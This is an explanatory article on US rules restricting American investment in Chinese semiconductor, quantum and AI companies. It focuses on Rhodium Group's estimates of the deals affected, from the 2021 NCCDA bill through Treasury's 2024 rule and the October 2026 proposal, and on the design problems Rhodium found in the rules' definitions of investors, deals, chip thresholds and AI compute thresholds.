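# Rhodium Group on US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors

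## What are outbound investment restrictions, and why does Rhodium Group study them?

Outbound investment restrictions are rules by which a government reviews, bans or requires notice of investments that its citizens and companies make abroad. Since 2 January 2025, the United States has had such rules for American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. In October 2026, the Treasury Department proposed a broader version. Rhodium Group, a New York research firm that tracks investment between the United States and China, has published analysis of these measures since January 2022, when they were still only bills in Congress.

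### Screening in two directions

The more familiar kind of American investment screening covers investment coming into the country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of several government agencies, reviews a small share of foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign owner control of an American business. CFIUS can examine a Chinese company's plan to buy an American chip designer, but it has no authority over an American fund's investment in a Chinese chip designer.

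Proposals to cover that second case were nicknamed "reverse CFIUS", which is somewhat misleading. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the name belonged to a bill that would have set up case-by-case review on the CFIUS model. The programme the United States adopted has no such review, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported, or carries no obligation.

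Even in this form, the programme departs from American practice since the Second World War. The US had long restricted outbound investment only through sanctions on particular countries, activities or entities, and through export controls when an investment involved transferring a controlled technology. In *An Outbound Investment Screening Regime for the United States?*, Hanemann, Witzke and colleagues (2022) found that only South Korea and Japan had formal outbound controls among the ten largest economies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A South Korean committee can block foreign investment by firms that hold "national core technology" developed with state research subsidies. Japan requires notice of foreign investment in a few industries.

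### The gap in export controls

The case for restricting outbound investment starts from a gap in export controls. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023) notes, for example, that the United States had extensive controls on exporting advanced chips but none on American investment in China's own development of the same chips. An American company that could not sell a chip to a Chinese buyer could still help finance a Chinese start-up designing a substitute. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, made this point in July 2021 when he spoke of investment flows that could "circumvent the spirit of export controls".

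Export controls are also hard to apply to early-stage technology, because regulators need a precise technical description of an item to control it, and some work in quantum computing and AI is too immature to describe that way. Investment rules can still apply to such work. According to Hanemann and colleagues, critics in Washington also complained that export controls go through a slow multilateral process and can be out of date by the time they are published, and that blacklists catch only the most overtly troubling companies. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology, underlies these concerns. Hanemann and colleagues thought it "virtually impossible" for Chinese firms to keep homegrown technology away from the military. If they are right, regulators cannot rely much on an investor's assurance that a start-up serves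 only civilian customers.

American policymakers worry about both the money and what their documents call the "intangible benefits" that come with certain investments: standing, networks, access to markets, managerial help and access to further finance. If a well-known Californian venture firm buys into a young Chinese AI company, for example, other investors take the company more seriously, the firm's partners introduce it to engineers and customers, and someone who has built several similar businesses advises its founders. Treasury has said it is targeting investments likely to provide both capital and these benefits.

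That reasoning also explains a large exemption, which covers most purchases of a few shares on a stock exchange. Such a buyer gives the company no advice or introductions. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, some members of Congress say that American holdings of Chinese securities also support Chinese firms in strategic sectors and that the government should regulate those holdings too.

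### Kinds of investment

Whether the rules apply depends largely on the form of the investment. Foreign direct investment (FDI) gives the investor a lasting stake in a business abroad and significant influence over its management. The usual threshold, which Rhodium Group (2021) also uses, is 10% of the equity or voting shares. For example, an American toolmaker that buys 30% of a Chinese supplier has made a direct investment. Greenfield investment is direct investment that creates a new operation, such as Tesla's factory in Shanghai.

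Venture investment is the purchase of equity in start-ups, from seed funding to the last round before a stock market listing. For example, an American fund might buy 8% of a Chinese robotics company in its second funding round. Portfolio investment consists of bonds and equity stakes below 10%, such as a pension fund's Chinese government bonds or its small stake in a company listed in Shanghai.

Rhodium calls direct and venture investment "active" and holdings of shares and bonds "passive". It counts venture stakes as active even though they are often below 10%, because a venture investor can have considerable influence over a small company. Rhodium records venture stakes of all sizes in a separate dataset to avoid counting any deal twice.

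### From a dropped provision to a statute

Congress first seriously considered the idea in the CFIUS reform of 2018. Early versions of that law would have let the committee also review outbound deals, such as American joint ventures in China. Lawmakers dropped those provisions after businesses lobbied against them, and instead expanded export controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies.

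On 26 May 2021, Senators Robert Casey and John Cornyn introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (NCCDA). The pandemic had added a second worry, dependence on Chinese supply chains, so the bill was broad. It would have required American businesses to notify a new committee under the Office of the US Trade Representative if they planned to shift a "national critical capability" to a country of concern, and the committee could have recommended that the president block the move. The capabilities included medical supplies, disaster recovery, military and intelligence needs, and sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, from agriculture to nuclear power. Rhodium estimated that up to 43% of past US direct investment transactions in China fell within the bill's categories.

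Congress did not enact the NCCDA, and the executive branch acted first, with narrower restrictions. President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, directing Treasury to require notice of some investments in Chinese entities and to ban others. Treasury published its initial thinking with the order, in a 48-page advance notice of proposed rulemaking (here the 2023 draft). The public had 45 days to answer its more than eighty questions. Treasury published a full proposal in July 2024 and issued the final rule on 28 October 2024. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025, as Nixon Peabody's *US outbound investment security program* (2024) records.

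The 2024 rule, which lawyers also call Part 850 after its place in the federal regulations, has a simple skeleton. It binds "US persons": citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States. It concerns their investments in "covered foreign persons", meaning people or companies that have ties to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and work in one of three fields:

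- semiconductors and microelectronics
- quantum information technologies
- artificial intelligence

The rules prohibit some deals and make others "notifiable", which means the investor may go ahead but has to report the deal to Treasury. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) describes the prohibitions as covering activities in chips, AI and quantum technology that pose a particularly acute threat to national security, and the reporting duty as covering other activities in chips and AI, but not quantum technology.

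The rule covers purchases of equity, certain loans, greenfield projects, joint ventures and some stakes in foreign investment funds. Its exceptions include publicly traded securities and certain limited-partner stakes of up to $2 million in funds. If someone makes a prohibited investment, Treasury can void the deal or force the investor to sell.

The programme continued after the change of president in January 2025. On 21 February 2025 the Trump administration issued its America First Investment Policy (AFIP) memo. According to Rhodium Group's *How Many PRC Issuers Could Be Affected by Expanded AFIP Outbound Investment* (2025), the memo raised the prospect of extending the restrictions to passive holdings of Chinese securities. It also proposed adding further sectors, including biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. The memo announced intentions and did not change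 the 2024 rule.

Congress then wrote the programme into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence authorisation law. The act dates from 18 December 2025 and runs for seven years. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries of concern, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. Congress kept the exemption for many financial investments, so the memo's idea of restricting passive holdings in general did not become law. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) points out one exception, which is that Americans must divest their interests in companies on an existing government list of Chinese military-industrial firms. Skadden also notes that the 2024 rule remains in effect until Treasury issues new regulations, which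 it must do by 13 March 2027.

Treasury proposed those regulations on 22 October 2026. They would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851 and rename AI "super intelligence", President Trump's favoured term. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported that the proposal would cover biotechnology as well as the technologies Congress had named. It would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases. The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment.

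### Rhodium Group and its data

Rhodium Group was founded in 2008 and studies China's economy and global energy and climate. It came to study outbound restrictions through its records of investment between the US and China, which are one of the few ways to estimate how much business a given rule would affect.

Official statistics serve that purpose badly. They appear late, and companies route money through holding companies and offshore vehicles, often for tax reasons, so a New York investment in Shanghai may appear to come from a Caribbean island. Official figures for the end of 2020 put American and Chinese holdings of each other's shares and bonds at $1.7 trillion, but Rhodium Group calculated that the true amount was at least twice that. Rhodium Group's *US-China Investment Monitor* also calls the Chinese government's data on direct investment unreliable.

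Rhodium instead counts deals one at a time. Its database covers acquisitions of at least 10% of an existing business, newly built facilities such as factories and research centres, and expansions of either, generally worth $1 million or more. Rhodium adds an acquisition only when it is completed and a building project only once it has broken ground. By January 2022, the database held nearly $300 billion of direct investment transactions by American companies in China since 1990, measured at historical value.

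The venture dataset is less precise because several investors usually share a funding round, and Rhodium estimates the American investors' proportional share of the total. Both datasets are proprietary, although an interactive version of the investment data is online.

Rhodium has published much of this work under the US-China Investment Project, which it leads with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit founded in 1966 to encourage understanding and cooperation between the two countries. Under an earlier name, the project's partners also included two business associations, the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai and the China General Chamber of Commerce in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *US-China FDI Project*.

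Rhodium has set out its analysis of outbound restrictions mainly in four publications:

- The January 2022 report by Hanemann and colleagues came out under the US-China Investment Project while the NCCDA was before Congress. It sets the bill against two decades of American deals in China and considers the wider consequences for the US economy and its allies.
- In August 2023, two days after the executive order, Rhodium Group published a note by Reva Goujon, Charlie Vest and Thilo Hanemann. They take apart the definitions in the order and the 2023 draft and place them beside trends in American and European investment.
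- The April 2025 paper from Rhodium Group is the work of the team behind one of its data products. It asks how many companies listed on mainland Chinese exchanges the AFIP memo's ideas could affect.
- Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud, followed on 30 October 2026. It compares the 2026 proposal with the 2024 rule and discusses how the change could affect companies and the truce between Washington and Beijing.

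Hanemann is a partner and runs the firm's China datasets. Goujon, Vest and Bouchaud work in the corporate advisory practice. Goujon leads client engagement there, and Vest manages client advisory and work on US economic policy towards China.

### What Rhodium sells

Rhodium is a business, and the restrictions affect its customers. According to its *Services* page, the firm offers companies strategic planning and reviews of their supply-chain and technology risks, and offers research and data to investors and governments. A separate product, *China Investment Risk Analytics*, screens Chinese securities and whole portfolios for sanctions exposure, military ties and involvement in AI, chips and quantum computing. Rhodium has sold similar screening as MPER China, which its *De-Risking US Securities Investment in China* presented as a way for investors to avoid problematic Chinese companies without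 selling all their Chinese holdings.

Rhodium claims an "unwavering commitment to independence" in *What We Do*, and its commercial interest does not obviously favour either side of the policy debate. Complicated rules bring it customers, but those customers have reason to prefer narrow rules. Rhodium is more likely to be biased towards stressing how uncertain and far-reaching a rule might be, because companies pay for advice on such rules.

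Some of the four publications are more closely tied to Rhodium's sales business than others. A nonprofit co-published the 2022 report. People who advise corporate clients wrote the 2023 and 2026 notes. The 2025 paper bases its estimates on data from MPER China and ends with a description of that product.

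## How much investment did Rhodium estimate would be affected?

Rhodium's best-known figure is that 43% of American direct investment deals in China were in industries named by the NCCDA, the 2021 bill. For the narrower restrictions that followed, Rhodium instead reported the trend in total American investment and counted the Chinese listed companies that work on sensitive technologies. None of these figures is a forecast of how many deals the government would stop.

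### The 43% estimate

Hanemann and colleagues started with 6,309 major greenfield projects and acquisitions that American companies carried out in China from 2000 to 2019. They matched Rhodium's industry categories to the bill's four kinds of "national critical capability" and counted a deal as potentially covered if its industry matched any of the four.

The vaguest kind was critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the same definition and lists 16 sectors that meet it, so Rhodium used that list. The choice matters a good deal because critical infrastructure accounted for most of the matches.

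The matched deals made up 43% of transactions, or about 2,700 deals. They were worth an estimated $110 billion, which is 45% of the $243 billion that Rhodium recorded for the whole period. On average, they were slightly larger than the other deals, at roughly $41 million against $37 million. There were about 135 matched deals a year on average over the twenty years.

The 43% is best read as an upper bound, because the bill was aimed mainly at transactions that move a critical capability to a country of concern, while Rhodium coded only the industry. Suppose an American parts maker opened a plant near Shanghai to supply Chinese car factories without moving any production out of the United States. Rhodium's method would still count the new plant, because vehicle manufacturing is on the CISA list.

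Hanemann and colleagues thought many of the matched investments likely posed no threat to the resilience of American supply chains. Car equipment and components, chemicals, and industrial machinery had the most matched deals, and they noted that much American direct investment in the 2010s was meant to serve Chinese consumers.

The bill's loose wording makes it hard to say how far below 43% the true share would have been. The bill also covered deals that "could result in an unacceptable risk" to a critical capability. Rhodium thought officials might even treat refitting an American-owned car factory in China to make electric vehicles as shifting a capability. In other respects, Rhodium's figure was too low. It left out venture investment, eleven further industries that the bill required the new committee to consider, and those dealings with Chinese-influenced companies outside China that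 the bill covered.

Rhodium called the result "a historical snapshot" and said it was not an estimate of what future deals the government might review. It worded its own conclusions a little more loosely, writing that as much as 43% of transactions "would have been covered" by the bill's broad categories. Bloomberg reported that up to 43% of deals would likely have fallen under the screening, and then gave Rhodium's caveat. Wong wrote in *US-China investment at risk of slowdown under Senate proposal for greater FDI* (South China Morning Post) that up to 43% of the investment "would have merited review".

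That last phrase is somewhat misleading because it suggests that someone had looked at the deals and found them worth investigating. Rhodium instead presented the high number as evidence that the bill defined "critical" too broadly and would expose a wide range of harmless investments to scrutiny.

### Direct investment since 2005

When President Biden signed the executive order in August 2023, Rhodium Group compared it with how much Americans were still investing in China. Direct investment had averaged about $14 billion a year from 2005 to 2018. It was $13 billion in 2019 and $8.7 billion in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. After a small rebound in 2021, it fell to $8.2 billion in 2022, a 20-year low and about 40% below the 2005–2018 average. China's zero-Covid shutdowns were disrupting business that year, so the 2022 figure may not show what companies would have invested in normal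 conditions.

These figures are yearly flows of new deals, and the businesses that American companies already own in China are worth far more. Rhodium cites the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which put the total assets of American multinationals there at $708 billion at the end of 2020. That is more than twice the nearly $300 billion of deals in Rhodium's database, partly because the official figure includes bank deposits and equipment that companies financed locally. In 2019 these operations brought in $573 billion of revenue and $38 billion of profit.

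Neither the NCCDA nor the executive order would have unwound existing investments, but Hanemann and colleagues considered them partly at risk because companies often build up their Chinese operations in stages and need new investment to sustain them. If that is right, the yearly flow understates the exposure of a company that already has a large Chinese business. Rhodium did not try to estimate how much existing investment would be affected.

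More recent work suggests that the decline has continued. *Decoupling Direct Investment* (Kallen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, found that US companies had reduced new investment in China and were increasingly taking earnings out of their existing operations there, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *US firms are pulling back investment in China, Federal Reserve analysis finds*. The note did not attribute the pullback to a single cause. Its measure of direct investment includes reinvested profits, which Rhodium's database counts only when a company spends them on a deal or a building project, so the two series will not match year by year.

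### Venture capital and its disputed peak

Rhodium Group estimated that venture investment fell much further, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022, a drop of about 91%. A handful of very large funding rounds drove the 2018 total, which makes the decline look steeper, but 2022 was still the lowest year in a decade.

The 2018 figure is uncertain. In January 2022, Hanemann and colleagues put that year's peak at $20 billion, followed by a fall to $3 billion in 2020. Rhodium has not explained why its later figure for 2018 is more than a quarter lower. The trend is downward with either figure, but anyone quoting the size of the peak should say which publication it comes from.

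American venture investment is hard to measure partly because it is unclear which money counts as American. The 2022 series includes every funding round with at least one US-controlled venture fund or other American investor. Rhodium usually classifies a fund by the nationality of its general partner, the firm or person that manages it. By 2023, Rhodium reported, some investors had separated their Chinese operations from their American and global ones. If a former Chinese arm kept investing under Chinese partners, its deals could drop out of the American total even though the same people were backing the same kinds of company. Some of the recorded decline may therefore come from funds being reclassified, though Rhodium does not say how much.

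The totals also include investment in industries that the restrictions do not cover. Rhodium found that the remaining investors were increasingly avoiding semiconductors, quantum computing and other technologies that national security officials had scrutinised. Much of the money from the previous five years had gone to biotechnology start-ups and consumer companies, which the 2023 draft did not cover. That draft therefore probably applied to only a small share of the $1.27 billion. Treasury's 2026 proposal could apply to a larger share of such investment, because it would prohibit investment in much of biotechnology.

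### Chinese companies on mainland exchanges

In April 2025, Rhodium Group turned from American investors to the companies that the ideas in the AFIP memo might affect. It looked at all 5,396 companies that issue A-shares, which trade on mainland Chinese exchanges. It used the technology tags in MPER China and searched company disclosures and other public information for keywords.

Rhodium looked for six technologies: semiconductors, AI, quantum, biotechnology, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. It left out hypersonics and directed energy, which are military fields with few listed companies. It also left out the memo's vague category of other areas tied to military-civil fusion.

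Rhodium found 2,134 companies developing at least one of the six technologies, or nearly 40% of the total. Together they were worth about $4 trillion in January 2025, 32% of the mainland market. Advanced manufacturing had the most companies (964), followed by AI (875) and semiconductors (716). These counts overlap because 690 companies worked on more than one of the technologies.

Of the 2,134 companies, 1,446 were in the three fields that the 2024 rule already covers. The other 688 would be affected only if the government added biotechnology, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. Rhodium described this increase as modest. The added companies are a modest share of all listed companies (13%), but they would enlarge the affected group by almost half.

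The 2024 rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so the 1,446 companies are not off limits today. All of them could be if the government removed that exemption and treated every company in a listed field as covered. Rhodium thought such broad coverage very unlikely and gave two reasons to expect a much smaller number.

One was that rules tend to single out particular uses of a technology. The 2024 rule, for example, names AI systems that a company develops exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes. To see which companies might attract that kind of attention, Rhodium checked the 2,134 against US government lists and its own data on military ties:

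- 30 companies were on sanctions lists that already bar Americans from investing in them.
- 248 faced elevated risk, because they were on another major US blacklist or had identifiable links to the Chinese military.
- The remaining 1,856, or 87%, had neither.

The share of companies with a listing or a military link varied widely by field. It was about half in aerospace and about 2% in biotechnology.

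Rhodium also expected the 2024 rule to affect few listed companies because its chip prohibitions mainly cover the advanced end of the industry, and many of the 716 semiconductor companies do simpler work. Rhodium pointed out that in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department blacklisted almost 40 Chinese firms for developing advanced chips or the lithography technology to make them. None of those firms was publicly traded. This supports Rhodium's expectation, but it also suggests that a survey of listed companies misses some of the firms that most concern US officials.

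Rhodium could not base an estimate on this reasoning because the memo set no technical thresholds. The firm called its figures conservative because they exclude companies listed outside mainland China, which include many Chinese technology firms.

The argument about thresholds has since weakened. According to Rhodium Group's October 2026 note, Treasury now proposes to drop the computing thresholds for AI and prohibit investment in any AI system, and to cover biotechnology mostly without technical parameters. It would also require notice of investments in companies developing or producing any chip the rule does not prohibit. The current proposal would still exempt many stock purchases, but if a later rule applied the same definitions to listed shares, far more of the 2,134 companies could be affected than Rhodium expected in 2025.

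### Treasury's forecast and its notifications

The Treasury Department made its own forecast for the 2024 rule using PitchBook, a commercial database of private investment. It found that 180 US-based investors had made around 318 deals in China's semiconductor, AI and quantum sectors from 2021 to 2023, an average of 60 investors and 106 deals a year. Treasury regarded these averages as a lower bound because the data were incomplete.

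For its cost analysis, Treasury tripled the averages to 180 investors and 318 deals a year. In effect, it assumed that each future year would have as many investors and deals as the previous three combined. An earlier version had only doubled the averages. Commenters objected that this was too low, and one said the impact would be at least ten times greater than Treasury's estimate. Treasury also assumed that investors would have to report all 318 deals. It called this a "theoretical maximum upper bound", since some deals would be prohibited and others would fall outside the rule.

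The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the rule, compared with more than 550 at the forecast rate. Even the average before tripling would have meant about 185. All the notifications were about semiconductors and AI, and the filers included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs.

There are several possible reasons for the gap, and Treasury has not said how much each contributes:

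- Investors do not normally notify Treasury of prohibited deals, because they are not allowed to make them. A deal that an investor abandoned leaves no record in the count.
- PitchBook's definition of a semiconductor or AI company may be wider than the rule's.
- The forecast used data from 2021 to 2023, and investment may have fallen since then.
- Some investors may have failed to file. Treasury has been monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or that nobody reported.

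Investors have to spend money checking even deals that turn out not to be covered, so the low number of filings does not show that the commenters were wrong about costs.

### American investors in Chinese AI companies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an independent estimate in 2023 using Crunchbase, another commercial database. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 (17%) of 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Of the deals with American investors, 91% were at the venture stage.

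The 401 transactions raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37% of all the money that Chinese AI companies raised in the period. This total is the full value of every round with an American participant, and CSET does not know how much of it came from the Americans. Chinese investors were still the industry's main source of finance.

CSET's 401 transactions over seven years average about 57 a year, which is coincidentally about the same as the rate of notifications to Treasury. CSET counted funding rounds in a single industry before the rule existed, regardless of what the company's technology was for. Treasury counts filings in two industries, and only for investments that its definitions make notifiable.

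An invented example shows how differently the sources would treat the same event. A private Chinese AI start-up raises $100 million, and two American venture funds put in $10 million each for stakes of 4%. Leaving aside the different years that the sources cover, the deal would appear in them as follows:

| Source | What it counts | How the deal would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Hanemann and colleagues, 43% estimate | Greenfield projects and acquisitions of at least 10% | Not at all, because the stakes are too small |
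| Rhodium Group, venture series | American investors' estimated share of each round | $20 million |
| Rhodium Group, April 2025 count | Companies listed on mainland exchanges | Not at all, because the start-up is private |
| CSET | Rounds with an American investor, at full value | One transaction worth $100 million |
| US Treasury | Notifications from investors | Up to two if the deal is notifiable, normally none if it is prohibited |

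Of these, only Treasury's count applies the legal definitions to actual deals. It is therefore the best evidence of how much investment the 2024 rule makes notifiable, but it provides almost no evidence of how much the rule has prevented. Rhodium's series for direct and venture investment measure the total flow of American money, without separating out the part that the rule restricts.

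## Which design problems did Rhodium find in the rules?

The amount of American investment the rules restrict depends on how they define the investor, the target, the deal and the technology. The NCCDA's definitions were the loosest. Hanemann and colleagues wanted Congress to narrow them, partly because leading members of a dozen congressional committees could each have forced a review of a deal, which they worried would politicise individual transactions. The 2023 draft avoided this problem by naming technologies and leaving out case-by-case review, but its definitions raised new questions. Rhodium Group thought the uncertainty might usefully discourage investors from restructuring deals to get around rules that Treasury had not yet written.

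### Who has to comply

Under the 2023 draft, a "person of a country of concern" could be a Chinese company, a government body or an entity at least half owned by Chinese persons. It could also be any Chinese citizen or permanent resident who did not have the same status in the United States. Anyone in this group who worked on a listed technology was a "covered foreign person". A parent company also counted if subsidiaries doing such work made up more than half of its revenue, income, capital spending or operating costs.

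Rhodium Group worried about how these definitions would combine. Its example was a joint venture between an Israeli chip company with American links and a non-Chinese company that employs Chinese engineers or managers. If, for instance, an American company had owned 60% of the Israeli firm and the partner had been Dutch, the American owner would have had to take "all reasonable steps" to stop the Israeli firm from making any deal that the rules prohibit for Americans.

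The draft could cover the venture even though no Chinese company is involved, because it applied to joint ventures that "could result in the establishment of a covered foreign person". If a Chinese engineer began designing advanced chips for the venture, that engineer would be a Chinese citizen working on a listed technology. On a broad reading, the venture would then have "established" a covered foreign person, and the American owner would have to block it. On a narrow reading, only a new Chinese business would count.

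Rhodium expected the broad reading to prompt human resources departments to audit for risky combinations of American and Chinese staff. Treasury said it mainly wanted to capture parent companies and their subsidiaries. The 2024 rule adopted the narrow reading for the example, because it covers joint ventures formed with a person of a country of concern, and the Dutch company is not one regardless of whom it employs.

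Rhodium also suggested that a European company with an American subsidiary might count as a US person, because the definition includes foreign branches of American entities. That reading seems to stretch the wording. A branch is part of the same legal entity, so the definition covers the American subsidiary and its offices abroad. The European parent is neither organised under US law nor a branch of its subsidiary.

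Americans who work for foreign companies pose a more serious problem. *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction*, a section of the US Treasury's 2024 rule, bars an American with decision-making authority at a foreign company from directing or approving a deal that the rule would prohibit for an American. Such executives can avoid liability by recusing themselves from the negotiations, the documents and the formal approval.

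According to Rhodium Group, the 2026 proposal would go further by requiring American executives at foreign companies to personally notify Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. For example, an American might be a director of a German company that wants to buy a stake in a Chinese firm packaging ordinary chips. Under the 2024 rule, the director can vote for the purchase without reporting it. The proposal would require the director to report it, even though the German company is not a US person.

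Rhodium expects this to complicate recusal. Foreign companies would have a reason to keep Americans out of lawful deals as well as banned ones. Rhodium had already warned in 2023 that multinationals might replace American staff. It now expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because of concerns that the current approach makes Americans a liability to their employers.

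### Which deals count

CFIUS does not review greenfield investment in the United States, but the 2023 draft covered greenfield projects by Americans. Rhodium Group pointed out that the draft could in theory cover a new factory inside the United States if the people and technology involved met the definitions. The 2024 rule fixed this by covering new operations only when they are in a country of concern. It still covers joint ventures wherever they are, so an American company that forms a chip venture in Texas with a Chinese partner may have to report it or abandon it.

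Rhodium also noted how broadly the draft covered indirect investment. Treasury responded that investors could otherwise avoid a ban by using an intermediary. For example, an American fund could invest in a Singaporean company knowing that the company would use the money to buy a Chinese chip designer. The 2024 rule restricts deals by Americans and by foreign entities they control.

Follow-on investment matters most to companies that already operate in China. In discussing the NCCDA, Hanemann and colleagues described refitting a car factory to make electric vehicles. If officials had blocked the refit, the owner might have had to retire or sell the factory. Treasury had not decided how to treat new money for a business that an American already owned when it issued the 2023 draft.

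The 2024 rule largely resolves the car example because electric vehicles are not a listed technology. It also exempts transactions between an American company and its foreign subsidiary if they support activities outside the rule or maintain covered work that the subsidiary was doing before 2 January 2025. An American parent can therefore keep an old chip-packaging plant running, but it cannot count on the exemption to start a new kind of covered work there.

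The car example may become difficult again under the 2026 proposal. Refitting the assembly line would still not be an AI investment, but a carmaker's Chinese subsidiary may also develop self-driving software. The final exemptions would determine whether the parent could finance that work. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) notes that the COINS Act signals changes to those exemptions.

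Hanemann and colleagues also worried that a formal American review of an expansion might require a company to hand over confidential data about its Chinese operations, which Chinese data security law could forbid. The current programme reduces this problem because a company sends Treasury nothing if it concludes that its deal is outside the rules. The conflict can still arise when a deal is notifiable.

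The main financial exemptions have changed less. All three versions exempt most stock purchases, and the 2023 draft explicitly included index funds and mutual funds. It also exempted limited partners, who put money into a fund without managing it, if their investment was below a threshold that Treasury had not yet set. The 2024 rule set the threshold at $2 million and let larger investors qualify if the fund gives them a binding assurance that their money will not go into restricted deals. An American pension fund could use this option to commit $50 million to a foreign venture fund.

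These exemptions leave open the channel that was already growing fastest. Hanemann and colleagues expected broad screening to speed up the shift from active to passive investment.

### Chips

The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard, high fence": strict controls on a few technologies. Rhodium Group thought the chip section of the 2023 draft did not quite fit that description. For some activities, the draft used technical thresholds from the export controls of October 2022. It would have banned investment in companies making these chips:

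- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16/14 nanometres or below
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, used as working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less

The draft set no such threshold for developing electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out chips, or for making equipment for the volume fabrication of chips. An American toolmaker therefore could not have invested even in a Chinese company that made machines for simple, decades-old kinds of chip.

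Rhodium suggested that Treasury might be trying to stop American money from helping China expand production of older chips, which is a different aim from slowing China's most advanced chipmaking. Older chips go into cars and appliances, and the concern is that Beijing could use its share of the supply to pressure other countries. Rhodium contrasted the draft rules with the conditions on American chip subsidies, which limited recipients' investments in China but allowed expansion that "predominantly serves a foreign market".

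The Semiconductor Industry Association also objected, in *SIA Comments on Treasury Outbound ANPRM* (2024), that several of the proposed bans, including the one on design software, had no corresponding export control. An American company might therefore be allowed to sell a product to China but not to invest in a Chinese company making something similar.

Supporters of the programme can reply that investment is a separate source of risk. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities just as technology transfer can. On that view, an investment ban does not need a matching export control. The argument justifies restricting investment in advanced chipmaking, but it is less convincing for tools that make ordinary chips, where the concern is mostly about supply.

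Treasury's 2024 final rule did not add the missing thresholds. It bans investment in companies that develop chip design software or make front-end equipment for volume fabrication, regardless of chip generation. A chart by the law firm Pillsbury shows that the rule also kept the thresholds for logic, NAND and DRAM.

Rhodium Group lists several additions for 2026. Treasury would prohibit investment in companies working on radiation-hardened chips and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI processors. It would also ban investment in optical components for AI data centres and in inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, an older, less advanced method of printing circuits. Investors would have to notify Treasury of investments in high-performance computing interconnects.

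Investors would also have to report deals involving any other chip, including its testing and assembly. The 2024 rule already imposes much of this duty, since it requires notification for the design, fabrication and packaging of all other chips. Rhodium also puts equipment for mature chips in the reporting category. If that includes front-end tools, Treasury would replace part of the existing ban with a reporting duty and draw the kind of technical line that the 2023 draft lacked.

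### Artificial intelligence

Rhodium Group called AI the most open-ended part of the 2023 draft. Treasury was considering a ban on investment in companies developing AI software "designed to be exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance. It also asked whether "primarily used" would be better. Rhodium was concerned that most AI applications can have both civilian and military uses. Almost no product would meet the "exclusively" test, since a developer could avoid it by finding one civilian customer. The "primarily" test would require investors to judge which use was primary, often before the product had any customers.

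The 2024 rule kept the word "exclusively" in its test of what a system is designed to do. But it also added a ban on investment if the Chinese company intends the system for a military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, even if the system has other uses.

It also introduced thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bans apply above 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, according to a summary by Pillsbury. Investors must notify Treasury about models above 10^23 operations that the bans do not cover. They must also report some less powerful systems, including those intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

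By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. An investment in its developer would be notifiable, because that is above 10^23 but well below 10^25. If better methods let the developer train a much stronger model with the same compute, the investment would still be only notifiable.

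Rhodium Group gives a similar reason for Treasury's change of approach in 2026, which is that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. Treasury's proposal drops the tests of use and compute, and would prohibit investment in companies that develop any AI system, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

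The definition in US Treasury's *AI system* (2024) already includes any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using such a system, although Rhodium presents the inclusion of anything that runs on a model as a new, broader definition. The larger change is that being an AI system would now be enough for a ban. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) also describes this change as a flat prohibition in place of tiers.

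The table shows how the three versions would apply to invented Chinese companies. In each case, the company is private, an American fund wants to buy its shares directly, and no exemption applies.

| What the company develops | 2023 draft | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control software for farms and, it intends, the army | Notifiable | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Control software for warehouse robots, using a small model | Notifiable | Notifiable | Prohibited |
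| A general chatbot trained with 3.6 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A small model that recommends clothes to shoppers | Not covered | Not covered | Prohibited |

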